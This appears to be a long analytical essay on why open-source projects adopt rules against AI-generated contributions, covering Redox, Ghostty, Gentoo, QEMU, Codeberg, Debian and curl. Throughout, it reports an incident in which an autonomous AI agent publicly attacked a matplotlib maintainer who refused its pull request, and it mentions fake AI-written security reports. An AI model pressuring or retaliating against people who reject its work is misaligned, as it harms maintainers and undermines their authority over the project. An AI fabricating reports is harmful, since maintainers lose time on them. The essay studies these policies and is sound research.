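The fictional numbers from the worked decision show what a rule would have to achieve. Accepting a doubtful submission, with a 0.6 chance of being sound, was worth $-2$. Refusing it was worth $-30q$, where $q$ is the probability of retaliation and 30 is the harm. Refusing every such submission is better than giving way every time only if

$$30q < 2,$$

which means that $q$ has to be below about 6.7%. The maintainer in the example faced a 10% chance of retaliation. Over 100 doubtful submissions, they would lose 300 by always refusing and 200 by always giving way.

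A published rule could reverse that result by making attacks rarer. If enough attackers learn that pressure is useless, and $q$ falls to 5%, the expected loss from always refusing is only 150. The maintainer still has to follow the rule when a threat arrives. Suppose an agent makes an explicit threat and the maintainer puts the chance of an attack at 50%. Refusing now has an expected loss of 15 and accepting has a loss of 2, so a maintainer who judged the case on its own would accept. Attackers who expected this would have a reason to make threats, so the maintainer needs to make a binding commitment beforehand.

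The rule fails if attackers ignore it. At 10%, the rule leaves the maintainer 100 worse off than giving way would have, and the loss would be greater if the rule provoked attacks. This is a real possibility, since the matplotlib agent attacked a maintainer who had cited a rule. But giving way could also attract more pressure. If a reputation for weakness doubled the number of doubtful submissions, the loss from giving way would be 400, and refusing the original 100 submissions would be better even at 10%.

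All of these submissions were doubtful, but a blanket ban also excludes good ones. Suppose 20 of the 100 submissions have a 0.9 chance of being sound, which makes each worth 7. A maintainer who accepts those 20, refuses the other 80 and never reconsiders under pressure gets $140 - 120 = 20$ if $q$ is 5%. A blanket ban is worth $-150$ at the same $q$, and 0 even if it stops every attack.

Schelling's argument therefore supports a commitment not to yield to pressure, which needn't be a commitment to refuse AI code. But outsiders can check a ban more easily, because a merge made under pressure looks like any other merge. A ban also saves the work of sorting good submissions from doubtful ones, which the calculation leaves out. If that work lowers the payoff of a narrower rule by more than 0.2 per submission, a ban that ends all attacks does better. With these numbers, the choice between the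 two depends heavily on how much work reviewing takes.

### What pressure does to people

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm described resistance as a less calculated response. Reactance is the motivation to recover a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away, and it is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person. In one experiment by Brehm and colleagues, students expected to choose one of several records to keep. When they learned that one wouldn't be available, they tended to rate it more highly than before.

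On this theory, a reviewer told to merge some code or face exposure should want to refuse it more than they did before the threat. Brehm recognised that pressure also pushes people to comply, so the theory can't predict which reviewers will hold out. It also doesn't clearly predict a blanket ban, because the threat is to a reviewer's freedom to reject a particular submission, and a ban would stop maintainers from accepting others. Shambaugh doesn't fit the theory especially well either, since he upheld his refusal after the attack but held off banning the agent.

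Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, brought together research on individuals, groups and organisations. They argued that all three tend to become rigid under threat, taking in less information, relying on familiar responses and leaving decisions to fewer people. This can help if the danger is familiar, because the old response probably suits it, but can be disastrous if the situation is new.

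A project that became rigid after an attack would probably let fewer people approve code, close some of the channels through which strangers can reach it, and replace case-by-case judgement with a simple rule. This describes a blanket ban better than anything in reactance theory does. But Staw and colleagues counted any event with harmful consequences as a threat, including a shortage of resources. A large volume of poor code could therefore have the same effect as an attack on a maintainer's reputation, so a simple, centralised rule isn't evidence of hostility unless something else connects the two.

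### Redox closes the discussion

The Redox operating system has a rule that looks like a precommitment. Its maintainers refuse anything generated by large language models (LLMs), the type of AI that writes text and code. According to the wording quoted by OSnews, they immediately close anything "clearly labelled as LLM-generated", including issues and descriptions of changes, and ban people who try to get round the rule. The policy is "not open to discussion". Programmers were arguing about it on the discussion site Hacker News (2026) by 10 March, about four weeks after the matplotlib attack.

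Schelling would be most interested in Redox's refusal to discuss the policy. An agent or its supporters can't draw a reviewer into a long argument about whether AI code deserves a fair hearing, and the reviewer doesn't have to defend the decision on the code's merits. Moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum, went further and forbade requests for exceptions to their ban.

The word "clearly" weakens the commitment. One Hacker News commenter thought it made the policy less strict and asked about AI submissions whose submitters didn't disclose the AI use. Another commenter, on OSnews, described how someone might tell a model to drop its cheery tone, cut half the tests and add a few grammar mistakes. The rule works best against an agent that openly identifies itself as one. For other submissions, a reviewer still has to suspect AI use and perhaps defend that suspicion.

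Redox's maintainers give no reason in the quoted rule. The blog post *Redox OS Draws a Line* (2026) explains the rule as a way for a small team to protect its limited reviewing time, while a commenter on OSnews suspected that the maintainers were worried about licensing. Both explanations are outsiders' guesses, and neither mentions retaliation.

The timing of rule changes doesn't settle whether hostility caused them. The maintainers of llama.cpp barred AI from issues and discussions on 11 February, one day before Willison linked to Shambaugh's account of the attack. CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* lists six changes to llama.cpp's rules between 30 November 2025 and 21 March 2026, three of them before February, so the ban wasn't necessarily a reaction to the attack. When projects tighten their rules roughly every month, some changes will follow an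 attack by chance.

Other projects use similarly blunt language for reasons that have little to do with threats. The *AI POLICY* of attrs, a Python library, says that maintainers will close pull requests listing an LLM as co-author "without further discussion", and gives copyright as the reason. The project still accepts work from people who used an LLM if they remove the co-author tag and take full ownership of every line.

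The *AI POLICY* of a project called Loop comes closer to a rule about pressure, because it forbids people to use AI to keep reframing ideas that maintainers have already rejected. This protects reviewers from the kind of persistence that Collin faced. The rule suggests that some contributors keep pushing after a rejection, though pestering a maintainer is much less hostile than attacking one.

### Ghostty's route from disclosure to vouching

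Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has a better-documented history. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, uses AI heavily in his own programming. According to CodeNote, he introduced the first rule on 19 August 2025, requiring contributors to disclose AI use. In the discussion excerpted in freetonik's *GitHub Discussion on Requiring AI Tool Disclosure for Code Contributions*, he called disclosure "a common courtesy" and complained that AI was in many cases producing slop.

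Hashimoto (mitchellh on GitHub) merged a much stricter policy on 22 January 2026. It let outside contributors use AI only for issues that the maintainers had already accepted, and it imposed an immediate ban on anyone who submitted bad AI-generated work. He explained the change in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (2026). Like Wolf at GitHub, he argued that effort no longer filtered out bad submissions, and he wrote that their number had risen by "10x if not more". He published no count to support this estimate. He apologised for the policy and offered to keep helping junior developers who put AI aside while they learned.

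Hashimoto was plainly angry. He called the policy "an anti-idiot stance", not an anti-AI one, and 1984commitlog, in *the driver not the car*, quotes a warning that bad AI users "will be banned and ridiculed in public". But his anger was about wasted time, and he mentioned no threat or personal attack. Almost any irritated maintainer would count as evidence for reactance if we stretched the theory to treat the flood as a threat to Hashimoto's freedom to spend his evenings as he liked.

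CodeNote reports that on 15 February, a few days after the matplotlib attack, Ghostty began to require that a maintainer vouch for each first-time contributor. The attack could conceivably have hurried this change, but it can't have inspired the software behind it, which Hashimoto had already written. ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), a record of the code repository, shows that he created it on 5 February, and Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, linked to it on 7 February. In his announcement, posted as mitchellh, Hashimoto gave the same reason as in January.

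Newcomers to Ghostty now open a discussion and describe, in their own words, what they want to change and why. They can submit pull requests once a maintainer approves. Software closes pull requests from everyone else, including past contributors who haven't yet asked for approval. The maintainers also keep a public list of people they have "denounced" for repeatedly breaking the rules or submitting poor work, and in Ghostty's contributing guide they invite other projects to use the list to block the same people.

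These changes tightened access for strangers more than they restricted AI. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* includes the threat of denouncement, but outsiders may still submit AI-assisted code if they disclose the AI use and fully understand the code. Maintainers are exempt because they have shown good judgement. Hashimoto blames the people using the tools rather than the tools themselves.

Ghostty's history only partly fits the threat-rigidity thesis. Fewer people now decide who may contribute, and a simple check has replaced some individual judgement, as Staw and colleagues would expect. But Hashimoto built a new system, which he called experimental, rather than returning to old habits. The pressure on him was the volume of work, so if the thesis explains Ghostty at all, it explains how a project responds to overload.

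### Public lists and disposable accounts

Denouncing people is meant to deter careless submissions, as is a threat from curl's maintainers to ridicule people who send bad reports. The earlier condition for sending a report, $pB > c$, compared the expected reward with the cost of writing it. If the sender also has a probability $d$ of landing on a public list, and would lose $L$ as a result, the condition becomes

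$$pB > c + dL.$$

Suppose that an accepted pull request is worth 50 points to someone's CV, that the chance of success is 10% and that the work takes effort equal to 1 point. Without a list, the expected gain of 5 exceeds the effort. Now add a 20% chance of denouncement. A programmer who has spent ten years building a reputation might value it at 100, so the total expected loss, including the effort, rises to 21 and the submission is no longer worth making. Someone running an agent on a throwaway account might lose only 1, the trouble of opening another account, so their total is 1.2 and they keep submitting.

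No one should rely on an agent feeling humiliated, and its operator may be anonymous, like MJ Rathbun's. Shame doesn't work on every human either. 1984commitlog repeats a remark from Hacker News that people who submit slop often lack the experience to see why they should be ashamed, and adds that they take it personally when maintainers push back.

Vouching deals with throwaway accounts better than denouncing does. According to its own description, mitchellh's *Vouch* software treats every account as vouched for, denounced or unknown, and lets projects shut out the unknown ones. An agent that opens a new account after being denounced becomes unknown again, which gains it nothing in projects that shut out unknown accounts. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick similarly concluded that when people can easily replace a bad reputation with a new name, online communities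 have to treat newcomers with suspicion, which hurts the honest ones.

But the barrier is deliberately low. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* quotes Hashimoto's view that newcomers need only introduce themselves and explain how they would like to contribute. Ghostty asks people to write their own introductions, but an AI agent could still write one. If the agent fooled a maintainer, it could submit code, but a reviewer would still have to approve the change before it was merged.

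The system's effect on the risk of retaliation is less clear. When software closes a request automatically, no individual reviewer has refused it, so an aggrieved agent has no obvious person to write about. Denouncing someone on a public list is much more personal. Such a list best deters people with a reputation to lose, but they also have the strongest reason to retaliate if they think they don't belong on it. A project could therefore get fewer bad submissions but more bitter disputes.

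Sharing the lists could make abuse more harmful. Nicola (2026), in *Call for review*, a message to the developers of the mapping library GDAL, predicted that such a tool would be "rife with abuse". He expected somebody to search GitHub for people whose projects contain instructions for AI agents and circulate their names, and others to denounce people for their opinions. He wrote this only ten days after Vouch was announced and was not reporting actual abuse. But rosslazer, in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, has since described a website that collects the lists from across GitHub and calculates a score for each person. Vouches from popular projects count for more, and rosslazer hopes to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. An unfair denouncement could then follow someone well beyond the project where it began, much as Shambaugh feared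 the agent's post might follow him.

### Does anyone name the attack?

No project appears to have cited the matplotlib attack or fear of retaliation as its reason for tightening its rules. Redox gives no reason in its rule, and Ghostty's maintainers cite the amount of bad work. AerynOS, a Linux system in early development, rejects all AI submissions because of ethical, environmental, quality and legal concerns, according to Linuxiac's *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs*. Matplotlib's own rule on good first issues is still the closest candidate for such a response.

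Broader surveys don't identify hostility as a motive either, although they weren't designed to look for it. RedMonk's *generative ai policy landscape in open source* (2026) compares projects by their concerns about quality, copyright and ethics. Shambaugh himself helped fill gaps in the collection about two weeks after the attack. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular repositories, 26 of which discouraged AI use. It recorded what the policies allowed and required but didn't systematically classify the reasons for them. The reasons it quotes tend to be mundane. For example, the maintainers of Immich, a photo manager, complain that AI-generated code needs too much back-and-forth.

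Harsh wording in a policy doesn't reliably show why a project adopted it, because projects copy from one another. The maintainers of SearXNG, a search tool, warn in their *AI POLICY* that "bad AI drivers will be denounced", exactly as Ghostty's maintainers do. SearXNG's maintainers may have had the same experiences as Hashimoto, or they may just have found a ready-made policy they liked.

Strict rules can also cause hostility. Hashimoto (2026), in *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation*, describes arguments in which people were quick to treat each other as villains. One subject was the existing ban on LLM contributions at Zig, the programming language in which Ghostty is written. He disagrees with parts of Zig's approach but respects the project's right to set unusual boundaries. Anyone who found a strict rule and a bitter dispute at the same project could easily mistake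 which came first.

Maintainers might leave fear out of their stated reasons because workload sounds more respectable, or because they don't want to give an attacker more attention. But the lack of examples is stronger evidence here than it was for maintainers who give way, because a project that shuts out AI has to publish the new rule anyway. If the maintainers were following Schelling's logic, they would also want attackers to know why they had adopted the rule, since it can't discourage people who never hear of it. Ghostty's maintainers seem not to have had attackers in mind as readers. When a programmer complained that most of the January policy was no use to an AI agent, a member of the project replied that it was for humans to read.

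## The view that bans answer workload, copyright and accountability

No project names the matplotlib attack, perhaps because the attack had little to do with the rules. Maintainers say they refuse AI-generated code because it takes too long to review, nobody can be sure who owns it, and often no person will take responsibility for it. Those complaints could lead to bans even if no AI agent were hostile.

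### Bans that came before the attack

Gentoo, a Linux system, banned AI-generated contributions 22 months before MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, the developer Michał Górny argued for the ban on grounds of copyright, quality and ethics. He thought AI companies cared nothing for copyright. He accepted that LLMs could help people who knew their subject, but he didn't trust every contributor to use them well, because LLMs are "really good at producing plausible-looking nonsense". His ethical objections included wasted energy, the treatment of IT workers, spam and fraud.

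Gentoo's council voted on 14 April 2024 to ban contributions made with the help of AI language tools. Six members voted for the ban, none voted against it and one was absent, according to the minutes (Gentoo, 2024). In the proposal on Gentoo's mailing list, contributions included documentation, messages and bug reports as well as code. Gentoo can still package software that other projects have written with AI. The council agreed to reconsider if somebody could show that a particular tool raised no copyright, ethical or quality concerns, and several members said they didn't mean the ban to be permanent. A year later, it was still on Gentoo's wiki page *Project:Council/AI policy*.

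NetBSD's developers followed in May 2024. Their guidelines already required them to check the authorship and licence of any code they hadn't written themselves, to keep "tainted" code out of the system. In NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), a developer reports adding LLM output to that rule. Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) explains the concern that a model trained on millions of lines of other people's code might reproduce code that is under an incompatible or proprietary licence.

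NetBSD's rule appears in its commit guidelines, which it wrote for people who can already add code to the system. The rule mainly restrains trusted colleagues, so it makes little sense as a defence against hostile strangers.

QEMU's maintainers also justify their 2025 ban on legal grounds. Yang and colleagues quote the policy as it stood in February 2026, when it described the copyright and licence status of AI output as "ill-defined with no generally accepted, settled legal foundation". RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* still listed Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU as projects with bans in April 2026.

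Fear of agents can't have caused any of these rules, because even matplotlib's maintainers were only starting to see fully autonomous agents in early 2026. So the three projects show that maintainers will ban AI code without being provoked by a hostile agent, although maintainers who adopted bans later could have had other motives.

### What contributors certify

QEMU's legal argument depends on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that many projects require contributors to agree to. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, introduced it in 2004, after the company SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address to each change. By doing so, they certify that at least one of these is true:

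- They created the change, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- They based it on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence allowing them to submit it.
- Another person who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they haven't modified it.

AI output doesn't fit any of the three well. A court may not accept that someone who typed a one-line request created the resulting code. That person usually can't identify the earlier work the model drew on, so they can't check its licence. The model can't certify anything, because it isn't a person.

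Suppose a contributor asks a model for a function that reads dates, and the model reproduces 40 lines from a program under the GPL. That licence requires anyone who distributes the code to offer their own source code on the same terms. The contributor's project uses a permissive licence without that condition. A contributor who copied the lines from the original program would probably have seen its licence, but here neither the contributor nor the reviewer has any reason to suspect a problem. The lines could be in thousands of products before the copyright owner notices.

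A second doubt is whether anyone owns copyright in AI output at all. Open-source licences generally work through copyright, so if nobody owns the copyright in a piece of code, nobody can make its users follow the licence's conditions.

Lawyers haven't settled either question, and projects that rely on the same certificate have reached opposite conclusions. RedMonk found that the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux development, and QEMU both ask whether a contributor can truthfully sign off code made with AI. QEMU's maintainers decided that contributors can't, while Linux's maintainers accept AI-assisted code if a person takes responsibility for it. The maintainers of Godot, a game engine, presume that changes under 15 lines are too trivial for copyright, according to Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*.

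So the law permits a ban but does not require one. A project's decision depends partly on how its maintainers feel about legal risk, and perhaps on how they feel about AI.

### Different concerns, different rules

Copyright concerns best explain a blanket ban. A reviewer can test whether code works but can't see where a model got it, so AI-generated code carries the same legal risk whether it is excellent or poor. Refusing all AI-generated code is the only sure way to avoid that risk.

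Workload doesn't lead so directly to a ban. Yang and colleagues quote maintainers of FastAPI, a tool for building web services, who call low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". Yet Hora and Robbes found that FastAPI's maintainers encourage contributors to use AI, provided they add some judgement of their own. Other overloaded projects limit the number of pull requests. The maintainers of Kilo Code, an AI programming tool, ask people to keep no more than three open at once, and those of PocketBase, a small database system, have temporarily stopped taking any from outsiders because of "recent LLM spam". Limits like these are enough only for reviewers who don't mind where the code came from.

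Concerns about accountability mainly lead to rules about who is behind a submission. The maintainers of CloudNativePG, which runs databases in the cloud, tell contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer's question. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label suspicious submissions "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds. A person who used AI heavily can pass that test, but an agent whose operator isn't watching will probably fail. In a CNCF (2026) survey of people involved in its cloud projects, over half wanted contributors always to disclose AI assistance, and another 20% wanted disclosure in specific cases.

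This makes concerns about accountability hard to separate from fear of hostile agents. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous and mostly ignored what the agent was doing. A maintainer might ban such agents because nobody will fix the bugs in their code, or because nobody will stop them from publishing an attack. Both concerns arise because no one takes responsibility for the agent, and a ban addresses both.

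Some demands for bans arise from insiders' use of AI. A member of the committee that runs Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with the AI tool Claude Code. Yang and colleagues report that more than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. Because the pull request came from a colleague, it gave them no reason to fear an anonymous agent.

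### Codeberg restricts the projects it hosts

Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, changed its rules five months after the matplotlib attack. Its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI, as quoted in OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026). Voting closed on 22 July 2026, and about half of the active members took part. The new clause is point 2.7 of the terms of use, according to *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* from It's FOSS.

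The rule limits which projects Codeberg will host, but maintainers of hosted projects can still accept AI-generated contributions. Codeberg explains in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* that projects with a single developer and almost no users were using as much storage and computing time as some of its largest communities. A type of drive that had cost €700 a few years earlier now cost €3,700. AI companies' crawlers, which collect text and code for training, were also overloading its servers.

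Codeberg also gives as reasons maintainers' workload and "license laundering", in which a model reproduces code without its licence conditions. It describes a loss of trust as well, with some people accused of using AI when they hadn't and others telling their models to hide the signs. It doesn't mention agents threatening or attacking maintainers, though its list of projects that may no longer be welcome includes those that agents create autonomously.

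Codeberg isn't planning a mass deletion or extensive automatic scanning. It will probably tolerate small experiments and leave alone projects with an active community or a long history before LLMs. The programmer Armin Ronacher complains in *Codeberg Divides* that the rule is vague, because he couldn't say what percentage of his recent projects AI had written. He would have preferred a stricter rule.

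Five weeks after the vote, SourceHut, another code-hosting service, announced in *ToS changes and LLMs* (2026) that it would change its terms too. It had been considering restrictions for some time, but it began the announcement with Codeberg's decision. SourceHut was partly reacting to Codeberg, although someone who looked only at the dates could count both changes as reactions to the matplotlib attack.

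### Debian votes on eight proposals

The Debian developers' vote in August 2026 is more useful for studying motives, because supporters of eight rival proposals had to persuade their colleagues. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) contains all eight texts. The proposal to ban all AI-assisted contributions cited copyright, quality, harm to the community and ethics. Its supporters thought that AI-generated submissions would burn out reviewers, and that newcomers who depended on AI wouldn't learn enough to replace them. Zig's and Godot's maintainers share this concern about mentoring. The proposal's supporters also listed Gentoo's policy among their sources.

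Another proposal called climate damage "a deal-breaker" and asked people to avoid LLMs. A third listed many harms, including fraud, economic bubbles and risks to users' mental health. None of the eight mentioned an AI agent retaliating against a maintainer. People willing to bring up economic bubbles would presumably have cited the matplotlib attack if they had thought it would win votes.

The complete ban lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. It needed a 3-to-1 majority over that option because it would have changed Debian's Social Contract, the project's founding promises to its users. A milder proposal would have barred AI output from contributions but let people use AI for research and criticism. It beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192 but lost by 251 to 139 to the winning proposal, "Responsible Use of Generative AI". The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI,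 holds contributors responsible for everything they submit, and encourages disclosure without requiring it.

Six months after the attack, developers of Debian, one of the largest open-source projects, considered a ban, argued about it for weeks and chose a conditional policy. This is evidence against a general move towards bans. It is weaker evidence of how individual maintainers behave, because hundreds of people shared Debian's decision, whereas someone like Collin had to decide alone.

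### How common bans are

Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, OpenJDK and Zig, for a total of 281. Three researchers classified the texts by hand and found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions, while 42 policies (14.9%) forbade it. Only 15 policies forbade AI for every kind of contribution.

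Maintainers were stricter about conversation. Hora and colleagues found 78 policies that barred AI-written comments, discussions or reviews, twice as many as permitted them. The quoted rules are about keeping conversations human rather than stopping hostile agents. Fear of such agents might be expected to show here, since an agent that can't post comments can't argue with a reviewer in the project's own discussions. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database system, only warn that they may hide or close comments they believe AI wrote.

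The researchers also counted 188 measures against AI slop, including 91 for closing pull requests with little or no review, 39 for banning or blocking users, and 26 rules against autonomous agents. The rules against agents made up 13.8% of the measures but appeared in at most about 9% of the policies, so most policies didn't single out agents, even after OpenClaw had made agents easy to run.

A Linux Foundation survey in October 2026 produced a different figure. About one in ten projects banned AI-assisted contributions and about a third formally allowed them, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. The rest had no written policy or were still working on one. The survey covered 234 contributors and maintainers, so one in ten is roughly 23 people.

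Bans are more common in the survey than in the sample of Hora and colleagues. If a tenth of projects ban AI and a third allow it, bans make up about 23% of formal policies, compared with 14.9% in the sample. The gap is wider as a share of all projects. Even if all 42 bans came from the 2,000 GitHub repositories, only 2.1% of those repositories would have one, compared with a tenth of projects in the survey. Some of the difference probably comes from who answered the survey, since people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. GitHub's most popular repositories aren't typical either. Zig's maintainers moved from GitHub to Codeberg partly because they expected fewer people there to break their ban, so a search of GitHub alone will miss some of the strictest projects.

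It is also unclear whether bans are becoming rarer. Hora and colleagues compare their 83.3% with the 78% of policies that allowed AI in the earlier study by Hora and Robbes, and see no move towards restriction. But the earlier study counted policies that discouraged AI, while the later one counted policies that forbade it. The share that welcomed or encouraged AI fell from 51% to 7.1% between the studies, which is hard to believe as a real change over a few months. Together, the studies show only that a clear majority of policies allowed AI both times.

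The survey does support the view that workload matters. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, and burnout was their main worry about AI. Maintainers of smaller projects worried most about code quality. Three in four maintainers used AI themselves to help check submissions, which means many of those who complained about AI slop did not object to AI itself.

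### The reasons that researchers found

Yang and colleagues looked for reasons as well as rules. They read the contribution guides and security policies of their 67 projects, along with announcements and the discussions in which maintainers had introduced the rules. They didn't work from a fixed list of motives, but added categories as they read and stopped looking for projects when new ones no longer produced any. They ended up with seven areas of concern:

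- reviewers' limited time, and contributors who can't explain or take responsibility for their code;
- AI-written comments and descriptions that add nothing to a discussion;
- bug reports that look plausible but lack the details needed to act on them;
- invented security reports that take priority over other work;
- rewards that encourage people to submit work in bad faith;
- uncertain copyright, licensing and origins;
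- hosting platforms that promote AI tools without giving maintainers enough control over the results.

The list doesn't include retaliation. The closest item is bad faith, which Yang and colleagues illustrate with people who invent security flaws to collect a bounty. These people want money, and nothing suggests they would attack a triager who rejected their reports.

The researchers also sorted the projects by how maintainers understood the problem. In 40 projects, maintainers accepted AI contributions if a person checked them and took responsibility. In 14, they saw risks that ordinary review couldn't remove, such as tainted code, and tried to keep AI contributions out. In the other 13, they applied their usual quality standards whether or not anyone had used AI.

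Yang and colleagues then identified 12 strategies. Maintainers rejected some kinds of AI work outright, required disclosure, made contributors check licences, held them accountable, demanded evidence such as test results, and wrote instructions for AI tools. They also insisted on small changes that addressed an agreed problem, limited the queue, closed submissions or banned people, set stricter rules for security reports, moved to other channels or platforms, and removed rewards. None was specifically meant to protect reviewers from reprisals, for example by keeping their names out of refusals.

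The timing limits what we can conclude from this. The researchers used the versions available in February 2026, and half of the repositories with a known date had adopted their policies by November 2025. Most maintainers had therefore written their rules before the attack. Yang and colleagues quote a matplotlib maintainer, in words that closely match Hoffmann's comment on MJ Rathbun's pull request, but only to illustrate the burden of reviewing.

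RedMonk's survey is a little later but can't fill the gap, because it had no category for fear of attack. It grew from 32 organisations to more than 80 as readers sent in policies, and 72 had formal ones. Most put reviewers' time and code quality ahead of legal concerns. RedMonk also noted that bans had spread from low-level system software to game engines and desktop programs, such as the image editor GIMP, often for reasons of quality or philosophy.

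### Whether maintainers would admit to fear

People write policies to tell contributors what to do, and a rule against agents works equally well if it doesn't mention that the maintainers are afraid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't study private discussions and leave interviews with maintainers to future research.

The notes that programmers attach to their changes are less formal than policies and might reveal more. Hora and colleagues examined 196 of these notes, from the histories of 92 files devoted to AI policy, and found 31 that clearly explained a change. Eight were about quality, seven about disclosure, five about accountability, and five about making the policy easier to find. Three extended a policy to new activities, and three restricted AI use.

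Even these notes often give a rule without the reason for it. One records that maintainers had decided to "explicitly forbid agents from interacting with our repository". They could have been responding to overload, the matplotlib attack or an unpublished incident. The other two restrictions bar AI from issues that are labelled as easy and come with instructions, much like matplotlib's rule on good first issues. Because maintainers elsewhere also wanted to keep such tasks for people, matplotlib's rule looks less like a special response to MJ Rathbun.

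Several policies name OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, so their writers had recent agents in mind, but the wording is usually about unsupervised work or high volume. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, threaten to ban accounts, whether run by a human or a bot, for "automated mass pull requests". They and the maintainers of attrs forbid "unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw" in identical words. This is probably another case of copying, in which case a tally of policies would count one maintainer's motive twice.

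### Separating the causes

Of the 92 policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, eight dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026. Steady growth could have produced these totals without any effect from the attack. The count rose from eight at the end of December to 92 at the end of August, an 11.5-fold increase that doubling every 2.3 months would produce without any jump in February. Some of the files are also newer than the rules inside them, because maintainers moved existing policies out of their general contribution guides.

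Other things changed at about the same time. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, according to *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of events in open source. Clawdbot, which became OpenClaw in January, also came out in November. Linux developers were already discussing rules for AI contributions, and the maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request. By March 2026, Axios was reporting that some projects received hundreds of bug reports at once. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project had previously received two or three a week.

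To separate these causes, researchers would first need the date of each rule change, to the day if possible. Monthly figures aren't precise enough, because OpenClaw got its name only about two weeks before the attack. Researchers should also record when maintainers first proposed each rule, because a ban proposed in January and adopted in March can't have been a response to something that happened in February.

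Researchers could then compare each change with the project's workload. If maintainers tightened their rules soon after a surge in submissions, and projects without a surge did not, workload would be the likely cause. If projects without a surge also tightened their rules in the weeks after 12 February, the attack would be a more likely cause, especially if their maintainers had discussed it publicly. Those projects might still have been imitating others, which researchers could check by looking for copied wording and links to other projects' policies.

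The content of the rules would also help show why maintainers adopted them. Maintainers worried about copyright would probably restrict people's use of AI tools as well as autonomous agents, and care little about the number of submissions. Overworked maintainers would probably limit the number of submissions waiting for review and close poor ones quickly. Those who fear retaliation have more reason to make refusals collective or anonymous, or to have software issue them. No single sign is conclusive, since automatic refusals also save time, but several together would be hard to explain by chance.

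Dates and wording can't show what a maintainer was thinking, so researchers would also need confidential interviews. Before mentioning the matplotlib attack, they should ask maintainers how they decided to change a rule, because people who hear about the attack first may decide afterwards that it influenced them. They should also interview maintainers who didn't change their rules, some of whom may have been afraid to.

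Suppose 5% of the maintainers who tightened their rules did so partly out of fear, and all of them would admit it in confidence. Researchers would need to interview about 60 maintainers chosen at random from this group to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only half would admit it, they would need about 120 interviews. Finding nobody in a dozen interviews would therefore be weak evidence that no maintainers acted out of fear.

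An anonymous survey could estimate how many maintainers changed a rule partly out of fear of retaliation, without asking any of them to admit it directly. Researchers would give half of the maintainers a list of four ordinary reasons for changing a rule and ask only how many applied to them. The other half would get the same list with fear of retaliation added. If the first group averaged 2.1 reasons and the second 2.3, fear would have been a reason for about 20% of maintainers. The method needs many respondents. With 234, as in the Linux Foundation's survey, and answers that typically differed from the average by about one reason, the margin of error would be roughly 26 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 20% from zero.

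## What happened when curl stopped paying for bug reports

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, has explained his decisions about security reports as he made them and then described the results. Most maintainers publish a rule and write little about what happened afterwards. Stenberg's decisions affect many people because curl is in phones, cars, televisions and other devices, with about thirty billion copies by his estimate.

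### How the bounty went wrong

The bounty opened on 22 April 2019, with rewards of up to $2,000 for a security flaw (Stenberg, 2019, *the curl hackerone bug bounty*). HackerOne, which runs a website for receiving reports of security flaws, hosted the programme. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, paid the rewards for many years. By the time the programme closed at the end of January 2026, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*), or roughly $1,150 each.

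In the early years, a little over 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the share began to fall in the second half of 2024, and it dropped below 5% in 2025. In July 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) put the volume at about two reports a week and classed about 20% of them as AI slop. About three-quarters of reports were therefore neither vulnerabilities nor recognisable AI slop. Some of these identified ordinary bugs. Others were what Stenberg called "human slop", which was just as bad but not obviously AI-generated, though he often suspected it was.

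A convincing fake report could take a long time to dismiss. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave on 1 February, describes a May 2025 report about HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The sender included what looked like a working demonstration, along with output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function supposedly at fault didn't exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it.

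Pull requests gave curl's maintainers much less trouble. About 200 automatic checks run on each one, and nobody needs to look at a change until it passes them. The maintainers have no similar checks for a written claim that curl is vulnerable.

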